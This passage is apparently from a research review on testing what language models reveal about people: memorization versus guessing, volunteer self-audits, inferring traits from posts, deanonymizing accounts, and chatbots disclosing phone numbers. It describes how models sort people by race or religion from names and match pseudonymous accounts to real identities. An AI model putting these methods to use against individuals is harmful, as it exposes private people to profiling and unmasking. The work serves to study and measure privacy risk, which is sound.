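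For such addresses, the better control is real people known to be absent from the training data. Their absence is easiest to confirm when the data are public and searchable. For a commercial model, a tester can look for people whose records appeared after its training cutoff. Dasanaike compared 400 North Carolina voters who first registered in 2025 with 400 who had registered by 2010. Gemini was right about 81.8% of the new voters and 84.5% of the others. With groups this small, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 8 percentage points, so memory could still have contributed a little. The new voters may also have been on the web for years, even though they were absent from earlier voter files.

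### Subtracting the guessing baseline

*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022) explains how to separate memory from guessing in artificial datasets made to resemble real ones. It uses a main attack on people in the original data, a naive attack that guesses at random, and a control attack on people outside the original data. The control attack measures how much an attacker could infer about anyone in the same population, whether or not their record was used.

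A test of a language model can follow the same plan. The made-up results below cover 200 subjects and 200 similar people who do not appear in the training data.

| Fact | Most common answer | Absent people | Subjects | Subjects minus absent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 52% | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Occupation | 5% | 7% | 14% | 7 points |
| Phone number | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2 points |

The model identifies people's sex far more accurately than anything else about them, but this is little evidence of memory, because it does almost as well for people absent from its training data. For occupation, it is right about the subjects twice as often as about the absent people, so about half of its 28 correct answers about the subjects were probably guesses, though the comparison doesn't show which ones.

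The most common answer would have been a poor baseline for sex. Subtracting 52% instead of 95% would have counted 44 percentage points of the model's accuracy as memory, when nearly all of them came from first names.

The difference slightly understates how many facts a model knows, because some of the people it knows about are people it would have guessed correctly anyway. Suppose it knows the fact for a share k of the subjects and guesses for the rest, with the same success rate g as for the absent people. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, which gives:

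k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

For occupation, k is 0.07 / 0.93, or 7.5%. For sex, it is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%, but that figure is almost meaningless because, with 200 people in each group, the one-point difference has a margin of error of about four points. The true value of k could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Facts that are easy to guess are therefore a poor way to measure memory, however many the model gets right.

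The calculation also depends on how similar the two groups are. If the absent people have names that are harder to interpret, g will be too low and the model will appear to remember more than it does.

### Whether a correct guess is a leak

Suppose Wenna's email address is in the training data, but the model guesses it from her name instead of recalling it. Luo and colleagues would not count this as memorization, and they argue that tests that count it overstate the privacy risk. Makhlouf and colleagues would still count it as a leak, because "either way a real person's contact detail is exposed".

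The low-overlap hit rate measures whether a model retained details that the prompt didn't give away. This matters to a developer deciding whether to remove pages from the training data, because removing the pages that list Wenna's address wouldn't stop a model from guessing it from her name. The number of verified addresses measures how many of the real addresses in the training data the model produces, whether it remembers or guesses them. It leaves out correct guesses of addresses that weren't in the training data, although those expose real people too.

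Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues go further than Luo and colleagues. They argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that inferring something about a person from general statistics is science, not a breach of privacy. By this reasoning, a model that guesses Wenna's native language from her surname doesn't violate her privacy, because it could make the same guess if no page had ever mentioned her.

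Jayaraman and Evans reply that this is true only if the attacker already knows the statistics. In one of their tests, an attacker tried to pick out 100 Hispanic people from a larger set of records. With 50 sample records to learn from, 24% of the attacker's picks were correct without the model and 50% were correct with access to its internal workings. With 5,000 sample records, the figures were 62% and 64%. The model therefore helped much only when the attacker knew little about the population.

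Their argument suggests comparing the model with what a stranger could do without it. By that standard, GPT-Neo added nothing to the risk for people whose colleagues' addresses were known, because a simple rule guessed their addresses more accurately. Dasanaike's results are more worrying. For voters whose surnames were missing from the census list, Gemini identified race correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 42.9% for a standard method based on surname and county statistics. In Lebanon, where no public tables link names to religious sects, it used names and localities to identify the correct sect, out of seven, for 66.5% of voters. Gemini may not have memorized any of these voters, but it gives anyone with a list of names a way to sort them by race or religion.

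## Asking volunteers to check what a model says about them

Dasanaike could check Gemini's answers because voter files record people's race. No public file records the colour of Wenna's eyes or who taught her to tune pianos, but she could answer both questions herself. In a self-audit, a volunteer agrees to have a model tested on their own name, provides the correct answers and judges the model's. Researchers can then check facts that may never have appeared online, without investigating anyone who hasn't agreed to it, but they have to rely on what the volunteers tell them.

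### Supplying all but one detail

*ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early tool for this. A user enters several of their own details, and the tool puts all but one into a prompt and checks whether the model supplies the missing one. Wenna might enter her name, email address, street and phone number, and the tool would prompt the model with the first three to see whether it continues with her phone number.

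When a model's interface gives probabilities, the tool also computes how likely the model is to produce the true detail. Kim and colleagues then report the share of people for whom this probability is above 1/k:

share(k) = people whose true detail has a probability above 1/k / all people tested

If share(100) is 1%, then for one person in a hundred, 100 random samples would have at least a 63% chance of including the true detail.

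Instead of recruiting users, Kim and colleagues took the contact details of 10,000 people from the Pile and tested OPT-1.3B, an open Meta model whose training data included the Pile. The model seldom gave an exact answer. In one test it produced five correct phone numbers, apparently out of 10,000. But it gave the right email address about five times as often when the prompt included the person's phone number as well as their name. A self-audit that supplies only a name may therefore understate what the model would reveal to someone who already knows a little about the person.

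To control for guessing, Kim and colleagues compared how probable the model found each true detail and the same kind of detail from a randomly chosen person, using the same prompt. On average, the true detail was more probable for phone numbers, email addresses, street addresses and relatives. For universities, the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison rules out the possibility that the model merely favours anything in the right format, but the model could still be using cues in the prompt. For example, a Cornish address makes a Cornish dialling code more likely, and a random person's number will usually have a different code.

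The tool would work equally well for a stranger who had some of Wenna's details and wanted the rest. Kim and colleagues say that only the people concerned, or someone with their explicit consent, should use it. They suggest a login that accepts only details from the user's verified Google profile.

### What GPT-4o got right about 303 volunteers

Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 adults living in 19 EU countries to use the tool, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each volunteer entered their full name, agreed not to look up anyone else, chose three of 50 properties and typed in the true answers. The tool then ran the two-letter completion test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed the volunteer the top five answers for each property. The volunteer marked whether the first answer was correct, whether any of the five was correct, and whether the output felt like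 a privacy violation.

The volunteers judged 45% of the top answers correct. The table gives the counts for 14 of the properties, along with GPT-4o's precision for the public figures in the earlier test.

| Property | Top answer correct | Fact was online, according to the volunteer | Precision for public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 101 of 107 (94%) | 93 | 0.99 |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 (84%) | 27 | 0.88 |
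| Native language | 43 of 56 (77%) | 37 | 0.92 |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 (72%) | 18 | 0.92 |
| Hair colour | 31 of 43 (72%) | 28 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 14 of 33 (42%) | 6 | 0.64 |
| Place of birth | 15 of 39 (38%) | 13 | 0.70 |
| Residence | 7 of 24 (29%) | 14 | 0.46 |
| Mother's name | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 | 0.62 |
| Occupation | 2 of 30 (7%) | 25 | 0.61 |
| Date of birth | 2 of 45 (4%) | 22 | 0.83 |
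| Height | 0 of 47 | 9 | 0.34 |
| Medical condition | 0 of 9 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Phone number | 0 of 4 | 2 | 0.16 |

Staufer and Morehouse give slightly different figures elsewhere in the paper, such as 74% for eye colour.

The properties at the top have few common answers, and a model can guess some of them from a name. GPT-4o did badly on facts with many possible answers, including several that it often got right for public figures. It named the occupation of only 2 of 30 volunteers, although its precision for public figures was 0.61. The comparison is rough because the volunteers marked the answers about themselves, while a program marked those about public figures and accepted loose matches, which may have let through some wrong dates of birth. But differences in marking are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

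The zeros at the bottom are less informative than they look, because a model that was right half the time would still miss four phone numbers in a row about one time in 16.

Staufer and Morehouse's main result is that GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 of the 50 properties. These 11 include awards received (2 of 3 correct) and the number of people the volunteer has killed (7 of 8 correct). The true number killed is presumably zero for nearly everyone.

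The 45% average also depends on what the volunteers chose to test. Sex alone accounted for 101 of the 421 correct answers. If the 47 tested properties counted equally, the average would be about 30%.

### Names and facts online

GPT-4o was right 50.3% of the time for volunteers who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% of the time for those who thought it didn't. We would expect this gap if the model was inferring many of its answers from names.

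GPT-4o was also slightly less accurate for people who described their name as rare (45.6%) than for those who described it as common (50.0%). If it had recalled many of the answers from training text about these people, it should have been more accurate for those with rare names, because a common name belongs to many people and the facts about them differ.

The best evidence that models recall facts about the volunteers, rather than only inferring them, is that accuracy was 60.8% for facts the volunteers had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. Staufer and Morehouse conclude that inference is "not the full story". But many of the facts that people put online are also easy to guess. The volunteers said their sex was online in 93 of 107 tests, and their height in 9 of 47. If accuracy depended only on the property being tested, it would be about 54% for facts that were online and 38% for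 the others, based on the published counts. The mix of properties therefore accounts for about half of the gap.

Memory may account for some of the remaining half. Of the 30 volunteers who tested their occupation, 25 said it was online, but a model can't always produce a fact that is online.

### Fragments of the true answer

Staufer and Morehouse's main argument against simple guessing as an explanation is based on less common traits. A model that answered "brown" for everyone's eye colour would be wrong about blue-eyed volunteers, but GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for blue eyes too. Staufer and Morehouse call such results "difficult to explain under a naive-guessing account".

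However, five of the 105 requests about a volunteer's eye colour ended in the first two letters of the true answer, such as "bl" for a blue-eyed volunteer and "br" for a brown-eyed one. The other 100 ended in random pairs of letters, which could not balance this because every pair contained at least one vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" never appeared among them.

The invented numbers below show how a model that knows nothing about two volunteers could still get both of them right.

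| | Blue-eyed volunteer | Brown-eyed volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" after random fragments | 9 | 9 |
| "Brown" after random fragments | 11 | 11 |
| Answers after the true fragment | 5 "blue" | 5 "brown" |
| Total for "blue" | 14 | 9 |
| Total for "brown" | 11 | 16 |
| Top answer | Blue | Brown |

Without the true fragments, the top answer would be "brown" for both. The comparison with "this person" would do little to prevent this, because the ranking gives 95% of its weight to how often an answer appears.

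Five requests out of 105 won't always decide the result. If the model answered "brown" to most of the random fragments, five answers of "blue" would make no difference. GPT-4o was right about only 6 of 15 blood types and 10 of 41 weights, even though the first two characters of a blood type such as A+, or of a weight such as 72 kilograms, are the whole answer. Many random pairs of digits are also plausible weights. Eye colours have fewer plausible alternatives, so a small advantage could matter more.

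Staufer and Morehouse also compared the fragment method with WikiMem's original method, which scores whole sentences, using Llama 3.1 8B and well-known people. The share of templates that counted as memorized rose from 5.6% to 53.9% for sex and fell from 77.0% to 41.9% for place of birth. A result can therefore depend heavily on the form of the probe, but the two methods differ in more than the true fragments, so these changes can't be attributed to the fragments alone.

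Names could also explain the blue eyes. More than a third of the volunteers came from Portugal or Poland, and blue eyes are more common in Poland. A model that guessed eye colour from the apparent origin of a name would do better than one that always answered "brown". Staufer and Morehouse call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that they can't fully rule out such cues.

A swapped-name control would distinguish between these explanations. The tester would repeat a blue-eyed volunteer's requests, including the five that end in "bl", under another volunteer's name. If GPT-4o still answered "blue" when the new name came from a different country, the fragments would be the likely cause. If it did so only for names from the same country, it would probably be inferring eye colour from origin. The tester could also send every volunteer's name with the same fragments, covering all the common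 eye colours, so that the fragments could not favour the true answer.

### Self-chosen questions and self-reported answers

Before the volunteer study, Staufer and Morehouse surveyed 155 other EU residents about the same 50 properties. The respondents were most concerned that a model might produce their phone number, residence or medical condition. But when the 303 volunteers chose what to test, only four picked their phone number and nine a medical condition, while more than a third picked their sex.

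Staufer and colleagues suggest that people avoid sensitive properties when the list also offers harmless ones. Volunteers also had to type in the true answer, which may have discouraged some of them. The study therefore has the least evidence on the facts people worry about most. Researchers could instead assign some properties at random and let volunteers decline, which would at least show how many people refuse each one.

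The volunteers were also self-selected members of an online panel, not a random sample of the public. They were 33 years old on average, 62% were men, and all were willing to enter their full name for about £1.35. People who guard their privacy closely probably stayed away, and they may also have less information about them online.

The researchers did not keep the volunteers' names, and the full answers stayed in the browser. This protected the volunteers, but it means nobody can check their judgments or count how often their names appear in a training corpus. Some may have entered a false name, which would lower the model's measured accuracy on facts such as date of birth. Others may have marked imprecise answers generously. For example, a software engineer who saw only "software" had to decide whether that was correct.

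The protection was also incomplete. The company running the model received each name with its fragments, and a fragment can be the whole answer when the answer is a blood type. Staufer and colleagues say some readers had mistaken the shortened answers for a privacy measure.

Cost limited the volunteer tests to GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. The results for GPT-5 and Grok-3 cover only public figures and invented names. To repeat the study on a newer model, researchers would have to ask volunteers to enter their names again. Staufer and colleagues describe the results as interim findings from an ongoing study.

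### Few violations, but most wanted control

The volunteers considered 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, were unsure about 9%, and did not object to the other 87%. Even when GPT-4o's top answer was correct, they called it a violation only 5% of the time. Their most common reaction was "neutral", at 68%, followed by confusion and surprise.

Yet 72% of the volunteers said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. The 4% is a share of outputs and represents about 33 of them. Even if a different volunteer reported each one, that would be only 11% of the volunteers, so most of those who wanted this control had not reported a violation.

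One reason may be that the volunteers had mostly tested harmless facts. Wenna might not mind a model stating that she is a woman but still want to be able to remove her phone number. Volunteers reported violations more often for sexual orientation, in 6 of 61 outputs. False statements about someone's health can feel intrusive too. None of the nine volunteers who tested a medical condition got a correct top answer, but one still reported a violation.

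The wording of the question may also have raised the 72%. The question followed a short explanation of the right to be forgotten and asked about "any personal data", and the volunteers gave up nothing by saying yes. Many gave reasons, though. Some said the data belonged to them, others feared misuse, and one wanted it deleted because it "might be riddled with errors".

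## Inferring facts about people from what they write

The volunteers who tested their own names gave GPT-4o almost no other information. In attribute inference, by contrast, a model receives text that someone wrote, such as years of forum posts, and infers facts about the writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, a city known for this unusual turn. This required some knowledge of Melbourne's traffic but no prior knowledge of the commuter.

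Being rarely mentioned online therefore offers little protection. A model could infer Wenna's town from her gardening posts even if it had never been trained on them. Her risk depends mostly on how much she writes and how distinctive the details are. Measuring that risk requires text by people whose traits are known, and a way to tell whether the model inferred a correct answer from the text or guessed it.

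### Traits that a human reader could find

Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. They read the comments, without asking the users for the correct answers, and recorded any of eight traits they could find: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. They could also see the names of the forums, and could search the web for the hardest cases. After about 112 hours of work they had 1,184 labels, and they kept the 1,066 they were at least "quite certain" about.

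GPT-4 received only the comments. Its first answer matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three did 95.2% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, which had only 40 labels. The smallest model tested, Llama 2 7B, reached 51%.

These percentages cover only the traits that a human reader could find. The 520 people have eight traits each, or 4,160 in total, and the 1,066 labels cover about 26% of them. GPT-4 matched about 911 labels, or 22% of all the traits. It may also have been right about some of the unlabeled traits, but there was no way to check.

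About a quarter of the original labels were at the easiest level, where people tend to state the trait directly. To see how much depended on such statements, Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, ages, organizations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the five traits the tool covers, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels and from 78.2% to 59.2% on the next level. At the hardest level it fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, a difference of one label out of 13. GPT-4 could evidently still infer a lot from slang and context after the obvious details were removed.

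### Invented writers and self-declared traits

In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of how often labels based on someone's comments are wrong. They invented 300 people, so they knew every trait in advance, and had language models write 7,823 forum comments as those people. When they read the comments and labelled the traits, 83% of the labels matched the profiles. If the Reddit labels were equally unreliable, about one in six would be wrong, and GPT-4 would have received credit whenever it made the same mistake as the labeller. The Reddit labels are probably more accurate than that, because real users sometimes state their age or town outright, while the models were instructed not to.

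The finished dataset, SynthPAI, includes only the 1,110 labels that agreed with the profiles. GPT-4 got 76% of them right. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower than on Reddit across the models tested, but the models ranked in the same order. The matching ranking is good evidence that researchers can use SynthPAI to compare models without exposing anyone. The results are weaker evidence of accuracy on real people, because the writing model was instructed to produce comments that strongly reflected each profile, and its stereotypes could help another model guess the answer. Dropping the labels that disagreed with the profiles also removed cases where the comments gave a misleading impression.

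*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three students' answers to labels giving age and sex. The students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Correct when estimating the 17-year-old's age without options |
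|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Three texts are too few to show how often models make such mistakes, but they show that a model can be confidently wrong about someone who doesn't write the way people expect at that age. A human labeller might also have taken the 17-year-old for an adult, and a test based on that label would have marked the models' mistake as correct.

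The coding scheme in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) could help measure what models infer about people from their writing. It sorts claims about a person into those the evidence states, those that follow from it in one natural step, those based on a stereotype of a group or occupation, and those with no support. Each model in the paper sorts its own claims, so a privacy test would need an independent check.

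Traits that people declare themselves are better ground truth than a reader's impression. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used the Reddit histories of 208 people who stated their age and sex in their flair, a short label that users can display next to their name. They filtered out direct disclosures and then applied Staab and colleagues' method with GPT-4o. The method's inferences were correct 92.1% of the time, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long. Flair can be false, and an age range counted as correct if it contained the declared age. Even so, this is stronger evidence that models can infer age and sex from real posts than the 2023 result was.

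The same method scored 88.7% on SynthPAI, compared with GPT-4's 76% in the original study. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 labels and their own rules for what counts as a match, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-4o is better at inference. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) finds that most errors about occupations and interests are mix-ups between closely related categories, so a looser matching rule would count many of them as correct. A larger model isn't always better at inference. Makhlouf and colleagues found that larger models generally inferred traits better than smaller ones from the same family, but a Gemma model with 12 billion weights outperformed a Qwen model with 14 billion.

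Khan and colleagues also examined how many posts it takes to reveal a trait. Their system cites the posts behind each answer, typically about 3% of a person's history, or about 14 comments in an average history of 450. When GPT-4o received only the cited posts, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. Guessing would score far above 7.5% for sex, so the model presumably gave no answer in most of the random-post cases. A fairer control would require it to guess. But deleting the cited posts also reduced accuracy much more than deleting random ones, which supports the conclusion that a small part of a history can reveal a trait.

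### What is true and what the posts support

Suppose a model correctly says that Wenna has no children, but nothing in her posts suggests this. The answer is true, yet the posts didn't reveal it. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates the private truth about a person from what their public record supports, meaning what it states or implies. The accuracy of a model's answers against the private truth is then:

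accuracy = L × R + G

L is the leakage rate, the share of questions whose answers the record supports. R is the reading accuracy, the share of those supported questions that the model answers correctly. G is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without support from the record.

The invented example below has 100 questions about Wenna, and her posts support the answers to 30 of them. One model always answers, and the other answers only when it finds support.

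| | Always answers | Answers only with support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 30 supported questions | 24 | 29 |
| Correct on the other 70 | 28 | 0 |
| Reading accuracy | 80% | 97% |
| Accuracy against private truth | 52% | 29% |

The second model is better at finding what Wenna's posts reveal, but its overall accuracy is much lower. The leakage rate is 30% in both columns, because it depends only on the posts.

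Guessing can account for a large share of a real score. Al Ameen wrote questions about 16 invented people and answered each with the most common answer among the other 15. This method got 798 of 1,515 questions right (52.7%) without using any text about the person. It got only 26.0% right on a different set of questions about invented companies. The two sets aren't directly comparable, and 16 invented people are a small sample for estimating how predictable real people are.

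In another of Al Ameen's experiments, reading accuracy changed while the leakage rate stayed almost the same. Al Ameen's software recovered 188 of 235 facts about the companies when template sentences stated them, but only 38 of 233 when a language model stated the same facts in unfamiliar wording. A tester who saw only the second result might have concluded that the articles revealed little.

Staab and colleagues scored only traits that a reader had found in the comments, so their 85.5% roughly measures how accurately a model infers traits that the text reveals. Labellers found 26% of traits, which is a rough estimate of how often those users' comments reveal a trait, though it misses any clues the labellers overlooked. Flair and the volunteers' answers about themselves are closer to a record of people's actual traits, including those their writing doesn't reveal, so scores based on them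 include lucky guesses.

### Matching accounts to people

A model that infers enough about a writer may help someone find out who the writer is. Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person, or to another account that belongs to the same person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on thousands of accounts. For each person, their system either proposed a match from a pool of candidates or proposed none. They reported two measures:

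recall = correct matches / people who have a match in the pool

precision = correct matches / all matches proposed

The system reached 68.3% recall at 90% precision when it matched LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, in a pool of 1,000 candidates. For 1,000 people, this would mean about 683 correct matches, 76 wrong ones and 241 people with no proposed match. With the full pool of 89,000 candidates, recall fell to 55.2%. At 99% precision, the paper gives recall for the full pool as 45.1% in one place and 33.0% in another.

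The true matches came from 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether the system could match the accounts again.

They also split the histories of single Reddit users in two and tried to match the halves. In one test, they separated each person's comments on a large film forum from the same person's comments on five smaller ones. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, but it rose from 3.1% for people who mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more. In another test, they separated earlier comments from later ones, with a year's gap between them. Even at 99% precision, the system matched about a third of these users.

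The main baseline was an adaptation of a 2008 method that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. For the LinkedIn test, it compared people on 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave rare ones more weight. Its recall was 0.1% at 90% precision. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores couldn't separate correct matches from wrong ones. The method was designed for tidy tables of ratings, so its near-zero recall exaggerates how hard the task is. A simpler language-model method, which compared numerical representations of the profiles' meaning, reached 26.3%, which is a more useful comparison for the full system's 55%.

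In all of these tests, everyone had a match in the pool. A stranger searching a real forum usually can't assume this. Suppose a system finds 60% of true matches and wrongly matches 4% of people, whether or not they have an account on the forum. If it searches for 100 people who all have accounts, it makes 60 correct matches and 4 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. If it searches for 10,000 people and only 100 have accounts, it still makes 60 correct matches but also 400 wrong ones, and precision falls to 13%.

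A stricter threshold reduces wrong matches but also lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, with such a threshold, a version of their system would still find at least 9% of the matchable Reddit users at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to establish this. Among a million people, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong match. The estimate requires that the system wrongly matched none of the 5,000 people in the test who had no match. But zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, or 600 wrong matches in a million.

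### People who had already linked their accounts

To check that an account was matched to the right person, researchers need to know who owns it, and the owners who are easy to identify often weren't hiding. Someone who puts a LinkedIn link on their Hacker News page has little reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a city. Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers but left such details in. They acknowledge that the edited profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts".

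Splitting one account's history in two makes it possible to test on people who never revealed their identity, but the account's owner had no reason to write differently in each half. Someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or a divorce may avoid the subjects they discuss elsewhere. The test with a year's gap also required at least 200 comments over three years or more, and the film test excluded anyone whose two halves had no film in common, so Wenna's ten gardening posts would not have qualified for either.

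Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for typical users, but argue that the rate of wrong matches should carry over. Even if it does, lower recall would reduce precision. Suppose the system makes 60 correct matches and 7 wrong ones among 100 people who had linked their accounts, a precision of about 90%. Among 100 more careful people, it might make only 6 correct matches and the same 7 wrong ones, so more than half of its matches would be wrong.

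In a separate test, an AI agent with web access identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%) but only 9 of 36 people from a Reddit career forum (25%), even though both groups had posted links to their LinkedIn profiles. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the career posts discussed software engineering without naming employers or projects.

The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists whose names they didn't have. These scientists had discussed their research in interviews that Anthropic published with some details removed. The agent proposed identities for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they note that they couldn't fully verify the matches. Scientists are also unusual because their published papers describe the same projects they discussed in the interviews.

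Volunteers who have never publicly linked their accounts could give researchers both usernames in confidence. This would provide known matches for a more typical group, although the people most anxious to stay anonymous would probably decline.

Memorization could also have contributed to the results. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models trained on text from Reddit and Hacker News, so a model might recall something about a user that the researchers had removed. They point out that matching improved when models reasoned more before answering, which suggests that recall alone can't explain the results. Staab and colleagues checked their Reddit comments for memorization and found only a few common quotes and web addresses. Testing models on posts written after their training cutoff would better separate inference from recall.

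### The case that memorization is overrated

Mireshghallah and Li think research overrates verbatim memorization. They point out that models usually train on huge, varied collections with few passes through the data, so they are unlikely to reproduce text word for word if it appears fewer than four times. Memorization also affects only people in the training data, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text someone gives it. Inference has also become cheap. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 did the work of their human labellers at a hundredth of the cost, and Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their agent investigated.

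The extraction results support part of this argument, since models rarely reproduced Enron email addresses that appeared only once. Mireshghallah and Li make an exception for fine-tuning, where they consider memorization a real risk.

Their count of research papers is weaker support. Nearly half of the papers are in the category for leakage of training data, but that category includes membership inference, unlearning, model theft and training with differential privacy, as well as the extraction of memorized text. The share on verbatim memorization must therefore be smaller, and some of the work in the category aims to prevent leaks of any kind from training data.

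The argument also applies less well to contact details than to most other text. Directories can copy an ordinary person's phone number hundreds of times. In both the Enron and Hubble tests, models reproduced much-repeated details far more often than rare ones.

Inference is also limited to facts that leave clues in a person's writing. A model might work out Wenna's town, age or income from her gardening posts, but not her phone number, because details like salt wind and ferries give no clue to its digits. Phone numbers were among the details that most worried Staufer and Morehouse's survey respondents, but a model can usually produce one only if it memorized the number or finds it somewhere.

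The two risks can also affect different people. Someone who never posts anything gives a model no writing to infer from, but a choir, an employer or a directory can still publish their number. Wenna could delete her gardening posts, which would help if nobody had copied them, but she doesn't control the choir's page. Even if the choir took it down, a model that had already memorized her number could still produce it.

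## Chatbots in use: web search, refusals and false statements

A chatbot may not give out Wenna's number even if its underlying model has memorized it. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and many add written instructions or filters. The chatbot may also search the web and find the number on the choir's page. A tester has to measure the whole system to find out what a stranger could get from it.

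A simplified formula shows how the parts combine:

P(number) = (1 − r) × [w × f + (1 − w) × m]

Here r is the share of requests the chatbot refuses, and w is how often it searches the web when it doesn't refuse. f is the chance that a search leads it to give the right number, and m is the chance that it recalls the number without searching.

Suppose the chatbot refuses 60% of requests for Wenna's number and searches in 90% of the rest. Half of those searches lead to the right number, and without a search the model recalls it 1% of the time. The chatbot then gives the right number in about 18% of requests. Removing the number from the model's weights would lower that rate by 0.04 percentage points, while raising the refusal rate to 90% would lower it to 4.5%. If the choir's page were the only place the number appeared online and the choir took it down, the rate would fall to 0.04%, provided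 the chatbot didn't answer from memory after a failed search.

In practice, the parts also affect each other. For example, a chatbot might be less likely to refuse to give someone's phone number if it finds the number on a page advertising piano tuning.

### Phone numbers given out in 2026

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The article covered research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, on how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a short notice published the next day, describes the research as ongoing and gives no results, so it doesn't estimate how often chatbots disclose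 numbers or how many of those numbers are memorized, found through search or made up.

ChatGPT probably found Novak's old number through a web search, but one conversation can't rule out that the PDF listing it was in the training data.

Pérez Colomé reported a Spanish case that is harder to explain. Between August and October 2026, an engineer received at least eight calls and messages from strangers trying to reach unrelated businesses, including an online pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. The pharmacy's customer sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave the engineer's number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp number. Most of the other calls and messages the engineer could trace also led to Gemini Flash, and one led to ChatGPT.

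Nobody has established why the chatbots give out the engineer's number. He has had it since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. According to *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026), the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini finds it plausible that the chatbots retrieve the number from pages that link it to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests instead that the models may generate it without any such record, because they produce some sequences of digits more often than others. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that Google also called it a possible hallucination and that an ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

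Either an old business listing or a quirk in how the models generate digits must have made the engineer's number much more likely to come up than others. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, so there are up to 200 million possibilities. If chatbots made up a million numbers and each possibility were equally likely, the engineer's number would come up 0.005 times on average.

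The ChatGPT message is slight evidence for a listing, though it is only one message, because two companies' models are more likely to have learned or retrieved the same nine digits from the same text than to have produced them independently. The empty web search is weak evidence against a listing, since a page can disappear from the web and remain in a model's training data.

Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, explains the case by saying that the model learned to associate the number with a nearby word like "pharmacy" and later used the number to fill a gap. This is possible, but Rueda offers no evidence that it happened here.

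### The same question with search on and off

A tester can narrow down the source of a number by asking the same question many times with web search on and many times with it off. The tester should start a new conversation for each run and turn off any memory shared between conversations, so that the chatbot can't repeat something from an earlier run. The tester should also alternate between the two settings over the same few days, because web pages and chatbots change.

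The invented results below come from asking one chatbot for Wenna's number 100 times.

| Outcome | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Wenna's real number | 0 | 31 |
| A wrong number | 6 | 4 |
| An answer without a number | 24 | 3 |
| A refusal | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The chatbot gave the real number only when it could search, so the web is almost certainly the main source. This doesn't prove that the weights lack the number. With search off, the chatbot never gave the number in 50 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or about 10% if refusals are excluded.

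Repeating a test matters because a chatbot usually samples its answers at random. If it gives Wenna's number in 5% of conversations, a tester who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. A tester needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

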